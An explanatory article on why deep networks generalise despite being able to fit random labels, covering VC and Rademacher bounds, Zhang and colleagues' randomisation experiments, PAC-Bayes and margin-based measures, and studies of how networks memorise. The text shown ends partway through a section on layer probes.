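# Two puzzles of generalisation in deep networks: fitting random labels and being fooled by tiny input changes

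## What is generalisation, and what did theory lead people to expect?

Generalisation is a machine learning model's ability to give correct answers on examples that played no part in its training. Deep networks, the kind of model behind current image recognition and language systems, often generalise well, but two findings from the 2010s made it harder to say why. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that an accurate image classifier can misclassify an image after a change that a person can hardly see. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that networks that predict well on real images can also fit labels that carry no information about the images. Researchers had reasons to expect otherwise in each case, and those reasons come from supervised learning, the practice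 of training a model on examples with known answers.

### How a classifier learns from examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A common test case is CIFAR-10, a dataset by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 small colour images in ten non-overlapping classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers.

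A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds some constants, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. For CIFAR-10, the last layer gives each of the ten classes a score, a final step turns the scores into probabilities, and the most probable class is the answer. One network that Zhang and colleagues trained, a small version of a design called Inception, has 1,649,402 parameters. Each setting of the parameters defines a function, and training searches among these functions.

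The search needs a measure of how wrong the network is on an example, which researchers call the loss. A usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 on every image; one that puts 0.9 on the right class has a loss of about 0.1. Counting mistakes would be more direct, but a tiny change to one parameter usually changes no answer at all, so the count gives no hint of which way to move. The loss does change, and gradient descent makes use of that. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard variant, picks training examples at random and moves each parameter a small step against its slope:

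w ← w − η ∇loss(f(x; w), y)

Here x is an image, y its label, f(x; w) the output of the network with parameters w, ∇ the gradient with respect to w, and η the step size. Training repeats this step over many passes through the data.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Training error is the share of training images that a classifier labels incorrectly, and test error is the same measure for the test images. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. When Zhang and colleagues trained their Inception network with two common aids, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, it labelled all the training images correctly and got 10.95% of the test images wrong, a gap of about 11 percentage points. A classifier with a small gap can still be inaccurate. One that labels every image "frog" gets exactly 90% of both sets wrong, so its gap is zero.

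The classical theory of generalisation assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. It gives no guarantees for inputs from any other source.

### Why a good training score proves little by itself

Suppose someone chooses a classifier before seeing any data. Its error on n random examples is then a sample average, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, this means that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence.

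The training error is less reliable, because the search picked the classifier for its success on the training images. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, on average one of them gets all ten right, and that person has no better chance than anyone else of guessing the eleventh.

Statistical learning theory answers this with uniform convergence: a guarantee that training error and true error lie close together for every function in the class at the same time. Whichever function the search returns, the guarantee covers it. For a finite class H the proof is short, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives it in two steps. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any one function misleads. The chance that at least one function in the class misleads is no larger than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most |H| exp(−2nt²), where |H| is the number of functions.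 (Zhao bounds deviations in both directions, which adds a factor of 2 and changes little.) Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for t gives

gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so searching a larger class loosens it only slightly at first. With 50,000 training images and a class of a million functions, the bound is 1.3 percentage points at 95% confidence.

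This theorem applies to any network on an actual computer. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that computers store weights at finite precision, so the class is finite, though it would be infinite if the weights were real-valued. We can therefore calculate the bound for the Inception network. At 32 bits per parameter, the class has at most 2 to the power 32 × 1,649,402 members, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 36.6 million. Dividing by 2n, which is 100,000, gives 366, and the square root is about 19. The confidence term adds only 3 to the 36.6 million, which makes no difference to the result.

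So the theorem guarantees only that the gap is at most 19. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) compares it to a promise that a network will err on fewer than 500% of new images. Lowering the bound to 10 percentage points would require about 1.8 billion training images, or a network with about 45 parameters.

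### Capacity: VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting the functions in a class is a crude measure of its capacity, because many settings of the weights give the same answers on the images that matter. Finer measures count how many different labellings of the same data the class can fit.

The oldest such measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, which applies to classifiers with two labels and has been generalised to more. A class of functions shatters a set of points if its functions can produce every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points in all eight possible ways, provided the points do not lie on one line. No set of four points can be separated in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension of lines in the plane is 3. In d dimensions, the VC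 dimension of linear classifiers is d + 1, or 3,073 for CIFAR-10 images.

The number of labellings a class can produce may double with each new data point until the sample size reaches the VC dimension. After that, the number grows only polynomially, so the class can no longer fit every possible labelling of the sample. A class has uniform convergence for every data distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a version of the bound in which the VC dimension times ln n replaces ln|H| and the denominator is n.

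A model with few parameters can still have high capacity. The functions sin(ax), with a single adjustable number a, have infinite VC dimension, because a wave of high enough frequency can match any pattern of signs on well-chosen points. For ordinary networks, though, *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) reports that known bounds on the VC dimension grow roughly in line with the number of parameters, and also with depth. The Inception network has 33 parameters for every training image. If we use its parameter count as a rough stand-in for its VC dimension, the textbook bound is again about 19. The bound is loose even for a linear classifier, at 0.82. Such bounds are loose because they must hold for the worst possible source of data, and photographs of frogs and trucks are not the worst case.

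Rademacher complexity is less pessimistic, since it looks at the actual sample. Take the n training images x₁ to xₙ, toss a fair coin for each to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, and ask how well the best function in the class can match the coin tosses. Repeat, and average over all tosses:

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The functions h answer +1 or −1, E is the average over the tosses, and the sum runs over the n images. A single fixed function scores zero, since on average it agrees with the coins as often as it disagrees. A class with just two members, "always +1" and "always −1", scores about 0.004 on 50,000 images, because one of the two matches whichever side of the coin came up slightly more often. A class that can produce every labelling scores 1. The bound on the gap is a constant multiple of R(H) plus a small term that shrinks as n grows, so a low score guarantees that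 good training results will carry over. The definition can also be run as an experiment, and Zhang and colleagues noted that it closely resembles their own test with random labels.

### The expectation that an unrestrained model will overfit

These theorems gave mathematical backing to the older statistical advice to choose a class with neither too little capacity nor too much. A class with too little capacity underfits, meaning that even its best member misses real patterns, while a class with too much overfits, meaning that it matches accidents of the training sample and does worse on new data. Textbooks drew test error as a U-shaped curve that falls and then rises as capacity increases. A perfect score on the training data therefore looked like a sign of too much capacity.

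Regularisation was the way to use a large class of functions and still generalise well. It means adding something to training that discourages complicated solutions. Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so large weights lower the loss only if they improve the fit by more than the penalty they add. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a layer during training. Data augmentation alters each image a little every time it is used, for example by random cropping, which makes individual images harder to memorise. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the reasoning, the full class is too large to generalise well, but a regulariser keeps the search inside a part of it with manageable complexity. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of the theory, turned this into an explicit rule: choose the function with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that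 rises with the capacity of its class.

The theorems proved less than this advice suggested. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that low capacity is necessary for a *guarantee* of good generalisation across all possible sources of data, but that a model may generalise well without one. A very rich class of models could still suit one particular kind of data. The bounds were also too loose to use in designing networks, and served more to justify habits such as weight decay. The claim that a model able to fit anything will overfit unless something restrains it was an extrapolation from the theory, though most of the field accepted it.

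### The expectation that small changes do not matter

The second expectation was that if a network classifies photographs well, changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to see should not change the network's answer. Szegedy and colleagues gave the reason that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". They also observed that earlier researchers had assumed networks would behave this way very close to a training image. Those researchers' arguments concerned the harder case of images far from any training example, such as a familiar object seen from a new angle.

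Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a more technical reason. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. If every value in an image changes by less than that, the file format can't record the change, and a sensible classifier should give the same answer.

No theorem about capacity supports this expectation. Uniform convergence concerns the error rate on new examples drawn from the same source as the training data, and an image altered to cause a mistake is not such an example. A network can therefore have low test error and still be extremely sensitive to tiny changes in its input. People expected otherwise because of what they assumed a network must have learned to score well.

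Testing the expectation requires a measure of how large a change is. The usual measures are norms, which combine the changes to all 3,072 numbers into a single size. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single number. For a CIFAR-10 image with values on a scale from 0 to 1, one change can be larger than another in the L2 norm but smaller in the L∞ norm.

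| Change to the image | L∞ norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| One number moves by 1/255 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| All 3,072 numbers move by 1/255 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| All 3,072 numbers move by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| One number moves from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L∞ norm counts a faint change to one corner of an image the same as an equally faint change everywhere, which is why *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the choice of this norm as reasonable but arbitrary. Neither norm measures what a person sees. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel substantially changes many of its pixel values, but few viewers would notice. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that researchers use norms anyway because "visually indistinguishable" depends on human perception and is hard to define rigorously. They therefore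 choose a norm and a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change that a test allows. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed within that budget so that the model gives a wrong answer.

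## Can networks fit labels that mean nothing?

Testing the expectation that an unrestrained model will overfit takes only a dataset and a source of random labels. Zhang and colleagues used a randomisation test, a method from statistics that compares a result on real data with the result on deliberately scrambled data. They copied a training set and gave every image in the copy a random label, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained the same network on both versions. Each image kept its random label throughout training, so a network could learn the labels one by one, but nothing it learned this way would help with a new image. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although the researchers had expected training to fail or at least slow down a great deal.

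### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues compared six versions of the data.

| Version | Images | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Original | Original |
| Partly corrupted labels | Original | With probability p, a random class instead of the original label |
| Random labels | Original | A random class for every image |
| Shuffled pixels | Pixels in a new order, the same order for every image | Original |
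| Random pixels | Pixels in a new order, a different one for each image | Original |
| Gaussian | Random noise with the mean and variance of the real images | Original |

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way keeps all the information but separates pixels that used to be neighbours. With random pixels, each image is shuffled differently and keeps only its overall mix of colours. Gaussian noise replaces the photograph entirely.

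Zhang and colleagues trained the small Inception network, a small version of AlexNet (the design that won the 2012 ImageNet competition) and two multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, on CIFAR-10. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters all over the image. In an MLP, every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next, so the design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. The networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, and the training set had 50,000 images. The step size for gradient descent started at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others, and shrank by 5% after each pass through the data. For the random labels, they kept these settings and trained without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation.

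The table gives their results as accuracy, the percentage of images that a network labels correctly.

| Network | Test, true labels, regularised | Test, true labels, unregularised | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 83.00 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
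| MLP, three hidden layers | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

(Regularisation means random crops and weight decay in the first and third rows, and weight decay alone in the others. Batch normalisation rescales the outputs of a layer within each batch of images.)

Every network trained on random labels scored close to 10% on the test images, which is what guessing gives. Without regularisation, the Inception network's generalisation gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels, though the network, the images and the training settings were the same.

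ImageNet is a much larger dataset, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Inception V3, the full-size version of the design, learned the random labels of 95.20% of the training images. Its accuracy on the test images was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues thought some tuning would probably have brought the training accuracy to 100%.

The networks also fitted the scrambled images. They began to fit random pixels and Gaussian noise sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because two photographs of frogs resemble each other more than two images of noise do, which makes the photographs harder to label differently.

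Random labels slowed training, but only by what Zhang and colleagues call a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling, and then fell quickly. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, for example, trained an MLP with 600 hidden units to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in the standard MNIST dataset. They trained for 20 passes through the data on the true labels, and needed 120 to get close to zero training error on random ones.

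With partly corrupted labels, the networks again reached zero training error at every level of corruption. Test error rose steadily with p, reaching 90% when all the labels were random. At intermediate levels, the networks fitted many wrong labels and still did better than chance on new images, so they must have learned the real pattern in the remaining labels while also fitting the noise.

### Regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient

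Zhang and colleagues also tested explicit regularisation, the standard safeguard against overfitting. They concluded that it can improve test error but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error".

Networks still did well without regularisers, which is evidence that regularisation isn't necessary for generalisation. On CIFAR-10, the unregularised Inception network gets 85.75% of the test images right. Weight decay alone adds 0.3 points and random crops alone add 3.6. Replacing the three-layer MLP with Inception adds 33 points, so the choice of architecture matters far more than either regulariser.

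Regularisation makes a bigger difference on ImageNet. Inception V3 scores 77.84% on test images with data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, 72.95% with data augmentation alone, and 59.80% with none of them. The unregularised network is about 600 times as accurate as guessing, but its test accuracy is 40 points below its training accuracy of 99.53%, so whether it "generalises well" depends on the standard. With all three regularisers, the gap is 14 points. The claim that regularisation is unnecessary is therefore much more convincing for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet.

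Regularised networks could still fit random labels, which is evidence that regularisation alone is not sufficient for generalisation. With weight decay at its usual strength, Inception and the three-layer MLP fitted all the random labels on CIFAR-10, and the one-layer MLP fitted 99.21%. Inception fitted 99.93% with random crops and 99.28% with random flips and rotations, although these two runs took more passes through the data and a change to one of the settings. On ImageNet, Inception V3 with dropout and weight decay fitted 91.18%.

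The one clear exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random labels. Some other networks also fall short, even without such regularisation. In a recent rerun, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), an LSTM, a network for sequences, did not fit its random labels perfectly. A strong enough penalty on large weights would presumably stop any network from memorising, so the finding concerns regularisers at the strengths people normally use.

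Two years before the random-label paper, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) found that a network's size was a poor guide to overfitting. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without regularisation, and kept adding hidden units. On MNIST, 32 units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as they added more, and it did not rise even when the parameters outnumbered the images. According to the textbooks, the extra units should only have made overfitting worse.

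Neyshabur and colleagues then tried to force the networks to overfit. They took 2,000 training images, relabelled them so that a small network could get every one right, and then randomised 5% of the labels. Larger networks still had lower test error. Because most of the solutions that fit the training data would do terribly on new data, they inferred that training itself must favour some kind of simple solution, perhaps one with small weights.

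### A small network can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few weights. Take any n different inputs, each a list of d numbers, and any n target values. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can output every target exactly. For the CIFAR-10 training set that comes to 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of what the small Inception network has. The network in the proof computes

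c(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·z − bⱼ, 0)

Here z is an input image made up of d numbers, and a·z is a weighted sum that reduces them to a single number. Each of the n hidden units subtracts its own threshold bⱼ from that number and replaces a negative result with zero. Replacing negatives with zero is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is the most common non-linear function in deep networks. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' results. The network has d weights in a, n thresholds and n output weights, for a total of 2n + d parameters. The proof has three steps.

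1. Choose a so that the numbers xᵢ = a·zᵢ are all different. Almost any a will do, because two inputs get the same number only if a is exactly perpendicular to the difference between them. Then sort the inputs so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
2. Put one threshold just below each number, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Input i lies above the first i thresholds and below the rest, so only the first i hidden units give it a non-zero value.
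3. Find the output weights one at a time. The first input involves only w₁, so its target determines w₁. The second involves w₁ and w₂, and w₁ is now known, so its target determines w₂. Continue up to wₙ. Each equation has a solution, because the new weight wᵢ is multiplied by xᵢ − bᵢ, which is greater than zero.

Suppose that three inputs have the projected values 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The equations are

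0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2

1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6

2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10

If the third label were 0 instead of 1, w₃ would be 8 and the other two weights would stay the same. The method works for any labels.

The example also illustrates why we can infer so little about a network's outputs on new inputs from a perfect fit to its training data. Halfway between the first two inputs the network outputs 2, and halfway between the last two it outputs −2, although every label is 0 or 1. Similarly, *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that trained networks that fit the same random labels still differ substantially on new images.

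The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Neyshabur and colleagues pointed out that even small networks are computationally intractable to train in the worst case. In experiments, however, gradient descent does find such weights without much trouble.

### Why the standard bounds cannot explain the difference

A defender of the classical theory could answer that training may only ever reach a small, well-behaved part of what the network could express, and that the size of this part matters rather than the capacity of the architecture. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), an update of the original paper, calls this size the effective capacity.

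Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label result rules out this answer. If the reachable functions had low capacity, training error would be close to test error for every source of data, including images with random labels. No classifier can be expected to get below 90% test error on those images, so training error would also have to be close to 90%. It was zero, so the effective capacity must be large too.

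Suppose a network can fit at least half of all possible two-way labellings of 50,000 images, which is a cautious assumption for networks that fit whatever labels they get. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, a counting result, then implies that its VC dimension is at least 25,000. The textbook bound on the gap, √(VC dimension × ln n / n), is at least 2.3, so it is vacuous.

Rademacher complexity fares no better, because a network that can match nearly every set of random signs scores close to 1. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the bound in this form:

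test error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.018. For a network with zero training error, the bound on test error is therefore about 1.018. R(H) depends on the images but not on their true labels, so the bound is the same whether the network learned to recognise frogs or memorised noise. (The formula is for two classes. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same observations hold for two-class versions of their experiments.)

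Becker and colleagues use accuracy on random labels as a practical estimate of Rademacher complexity. They trained an image classifier on the true ImageNet labels and attached an extra output layer that had to predict a random label for each training image. The extra layer had no influence on the rest of the network, and by the end of training it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. They then added a penalty that reduced this accuracy to chance. Lowering this estimate of capacity does not reliably improve generalisation. The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, but it lowered test accuracy for a different network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

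Uniform stability takes a different approach and looks at the training procedure instead of the class of functions. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call a procedure A ε-uniformly stable if

E[ loss(A(S); z) − loss(A(S′); z) ] ≤ ε

for every example z and every pair of training sets S and S′ that differ in a single example. The average is over the randomness of training. They prove that the expected gap is then at most ε. The idea is that a training example differs from a new one only because the network trained on it, and swapping it for another example changes the loss on it by ε at most.

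But ε has to hold for every training set, including CIFAR-10 with random labels. A network trained on a certain image gives that image its random label almost every time. If the image is replaced with another and the network is retrained, it gives the original image that label only about one time in ten, because nothing else in the data indicates that label. With a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the expected loss on this image rises by about 0.9, so ε is at least about 0.9. The bound for the true labels uses the same ε, although the actual gap there is only 0.14.

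Hardt and Recht also co-wrote the random-label paper, which describes the earlier stability analysis as "rather pessimistic" for deep networks because it allows only a few passes through the data. Some weaker definitions of stability take the data into account. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) develops one because uniform stability is "oblivious to the data-generating process". The weakest definition is equivalent to having a small generalisation gap, so it cannot explain why the gap is small.

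### What the experiment leaves standing

The experiment does not contradict any theorem, because low capacity guarantees a small gap but is not required for one. Some theorems tie high capacity to large gaps, but *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) points out that they only show that some source of data produces a large gap.

Kawaguchi and colleagues add that the gap of a finished network depends only on the network, its training set and the source of the data. If a trained network has a gap of 14 points, the gap is 14 points whether we think of the network as one of a thousand functions or as one member of a class that can fit anything. (Whether the random-label result called for a new theory at all is a separate dispute, which came later.)

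The experiment also does not necessarily rule out measures that depend on the labels or on the trained weights. In their 2021 update, Zhang and colleagues turned it into a test for any proposed measure of generalisation, which compares the measure's value for a network trained on the natural data with its value for one trained on the randomised data. If the two values are the same, the measure cannot be a good one, because it fails to distinguish a case where generalisation is possible from one where it is impossible. Parameter counts and VC dimension fail the test because changing the labels does not affect them.

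Dziugaite and Roy found a bound that passes. Theirs is a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a network whose weights receive small random changes each time it runs. The bound grows with the distance between the distribution of these weights and a distribution chosen without looking at the data. Training on random labels moves the weights much further, which makes the bound larger. These are their results for the MLP with 600 hidden units:

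| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Test error | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Upper bound on the VC dimension | 26 million | 26 million |
| PAC-Bayes bound on test error | 16.1% | 135.2% |

The bound for the true labels is well below the 50% error of guessing, so it guarantees that the network learned something. It is still loose, because the network with randomly changed weights has a test error of only about 3.4%.

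Other measures that pass the test are based on the size of the weights. This could work because irregular labels need larger weights, as the three-point example hints. The labels 1, 0 and 1 needed output weights of 2, −6 and 10, while the labels 1, 1 and 1 would need only 2, −4 and 4.

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network on parts of CIFAR-10 and calculated four measures of weight size. They adjusted each for the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score. All four were higher for random labels than for true ones, and the difference grew with the number of training images. That fits the idea that each additional random label takes up more capacity, while another correctly labelled image mostly repeats a pattern the network already has.

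Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, based a measure of a network's complexity on its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input. They estimated this constant by finding the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input and multiplying these factors together. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the margins alone looked similar for true and random labels. After they divided the margins by this measure, the random labels were clearly harder. By the adjusted margins, CIFAR-100 with its true labels was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random ones, which agrees with their network's high test error on CIFAR-100. Weight decay made no visible difference to the adjusted margins.

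These measures rank the two cases correctly, but a useful guarantee requires much more. When Dziugaite and Roy calculated the best bounds of this general kind for networks trained on real data, the bounds were vacuous.

Distinguishing a network trained on real labels from one trained on shuffled labels is fairly easy. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) compares two such MLPs trained on MNIST. In the first layer, 6.4% of the eigenvalues, numbers that summarise the structure of the weights, are outliers when the labels are real, compared with 76% when they are shuffled. The statistic clearly separates the two networks, but that alone does not bound a network's test error.

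In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues therefore set stricter requirements for a good complexity measure. It should provably guarantee a small gap between training and test error, fall when a wider network has lower test error, and track the differences in test error between training methods that all reach zero training error.

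## What does a network do when it memorises?

The random-label experiment shows that ordinary training can store tens of thousands of arbitrary labels, but not how. A network might keep something like a lookup table, separate from whatever it learns about frogs and trucks. Or it might use the same weights for both, in which case memorising would also capture some of the structure of the images. The evidence mostly favours shared weights, although learning and memorising happen at different speeds and affect different layers.

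### Patterns usually come before noise

When only some of the labels are wrong, networks tend to fit the correct ones first. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn simple patterns before they fit noise. A likely reason is that thousands of correctly labelled images of frogs push the weights in similar directions, while each mislabelled one pushes them in its own direction. Accuracy on new images therefore rises early in training, peaks, and then falls as the network fits the wrong labels. Arpit and colleagues also found that extra capacity speeds up fitting more on noisy data than on real data.

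The order can reverse, however. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on division modulo a prime number. In this form of arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They trained each network on half of the possible problems and tested it on the other half. The smallest networks that could do the task learned to solve new problems as soon as they had fitted the training problems. Larger networks fitted the training problems first and solved new ones only later, a delay researchers call grokking.

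Song and Ye explain the delay in grokking as a race between memorising the training data and learning the rule. For each size of network, they measured how many passes through the data it needed to solve new problems, and how many it needed to memorise random labels containing the same amount of information. Larger networks did both faster, but size sped up memorising more. Grokking began near the size at which memorising became faster than solving new problems. Across ten primes, ranking these crossing points by size gave almost the same order as ranking the sizes at which grokking began, though the crossing points were typically about 48% too high. Capacity alone doesn't determine whether a network memorises first, because some smaller networks had more than enough to memorise every training problem and still learned the rule without delay.

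### What random labels leave in the weights

Training a network on random labels can speed up its later training on different images, which suggests that memorising involves more than storing labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and then on 25,000 different CIFAR-10 images with either true labels or new random ones. The second round often went faster than training from scratch. Larger weights could not explain this, because the researchers had scaled the weights back to their original size between rounds. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, however, the second round went more slowly than training from scratch. In both setups, the final test accuracy on true labels was lower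 than without the first round.

The speed-up comes from what the early layers learn about the images. The principal components of a dataset are the directions in which the data vary most. Maennel and colleagues proved that, if the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, training on random labels gives the first-layer weights the same principal components as the data.

The proof uses symmetry. Suppose we flip the sign of every input's component along one principal axis of the data. The inputs keep the same distribution, the random labels are still unrelated to them, and the random starting weights have no preferred direction, so training must produce the same distribution of weights as before. But the flip would also reverse the sign of any correlation between the weights along this axis and the weights along another. These correlations must therefore be zero, which means that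 the principal axes of the data are also principal axes of the weights.

Maennel and colleagues found the alignment on CIFAR-10 with both random and true labels, even though photographs don't follow a normal distribution and true labels break the symmetry. The alignment probably held because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about what the whole image shows. The researchers then drew fresh first-layer weights at random, with the same variances and correlations as the trained ones. In a small network, this gave almost all of the speed-up, so the memorised labels can't have been the cause. They also calculated starting weights for three layers from the images, without labels. After 100 training steps, test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% from an ordinary random start. After 1,000 steps, it was 56%, compared with 53%.

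The slow-downs probably come from the later layers, whose units had specialised in the first set of images. When training switched to the new task, many of these units output zero for nearly every image, which left the network with less usable capacity. Wider networks were less affected.

An experiment by Becker and colleagues also suggests that memorisation happens in the later layers. After each of the 12 blocks of a transformer trained on the true ImageNet labels, they attached a random-label prediction head, an extra output layer trained to predict random labels. The head after the first block could predict almost none of these labels, although that block's output still holds most of the detail that distinguishes one photograph from another. Accuracy rose with depth. On a network with untrained weights, the head could not learn the labels at all, so its success after later blocks depends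 on how training changed the network.

Memorisation can also move between blocks. When the researchers penalised it in the last block only, the random labels became harder to predict there but easier to predict in blocks 2 to 6.

### The same labels, memorised differently

To find out how far networks that fit the same random labels differ on new images, Attri and Guth, in *Memorization in image classification*, trained three groups of 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10-sized data, one with true labels, one with random labels and one with random pixels in place of the photographs. The networks in a group had identical data and settings and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers then measured how much their predictions differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

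disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one class. If all 20 networks put all their probability on "frog" for an image, the disagreement is zero. If half put it all on "frog" and half on "truck", each prediction has zero entropy, but the average prediction is an even split with one bit of entropy, so the disagreement is one bit.

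With true labels, the networks mostly agreed on both the training images and new ones. With random labels, they came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they grew more confident and disagreed more. Across different starting weights, a new image was equally likely to get any of the ten labels. This rules out one simple kind of lookup table, in which every network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image and all of them measure similarity in the same way, because those networks would agree.

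The researchers also tested whether a network memorises each image independently of the others. If it does, the number of times it must process an image before fitting its label shouldn't depend on how many other images are in the dataset. They trained networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 images and recorded how many passes it took to fit 95% of the labels. Each pass presents every image once. The number fell as the dataset grew, roughly following

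t(n) = a + b/n

where n is the number of images. The constant b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three kinds of data, but a varied:

| Data | a | Passes for 3,125 images | Passes for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

(The numbers of passes come from the formula, with b set to 75,000.)

With true labels, a fall is expected because each frog helps the network to recognise the next one. Random labels offer no such help, and *Memorization in image classification* takes the fall as evidence that networks don't memorise images independently. A simpler possibility is that training has a fixed start-up period, followed by a constant number of presentations per image, in which case the images wouldn't need to help one another. These networks processed 108 images per update, so a pass takes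 n/108 updates, and the formula implies a total of an/108 + b/108 updates. The last term is about 700 updates whatever the size of the dataset, and could be the start-up period. The formula rests on a single run for each setting, and the experiments don't identify a mechanism.

### General information survives in the inner layers

The inner layers of a network that has fitted wrong labels can hold more useful information than its answers reflect. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained seven combinations of network and dataset on partly corrupted labels. In most tests, they replaced 20% to 80% of the labels with random classes. At intervals during training, they built simple classifiers, called probes, on the outputs of individual layers.

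One of the probes takes all the training images labelled "frog", rightly or wrongly, and finds the main directions in which the layer's outputs for them vary. It does the same for every other class. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to the layer's output for that image. A simpler probe, VeLPIC, uses a single direction for each class.

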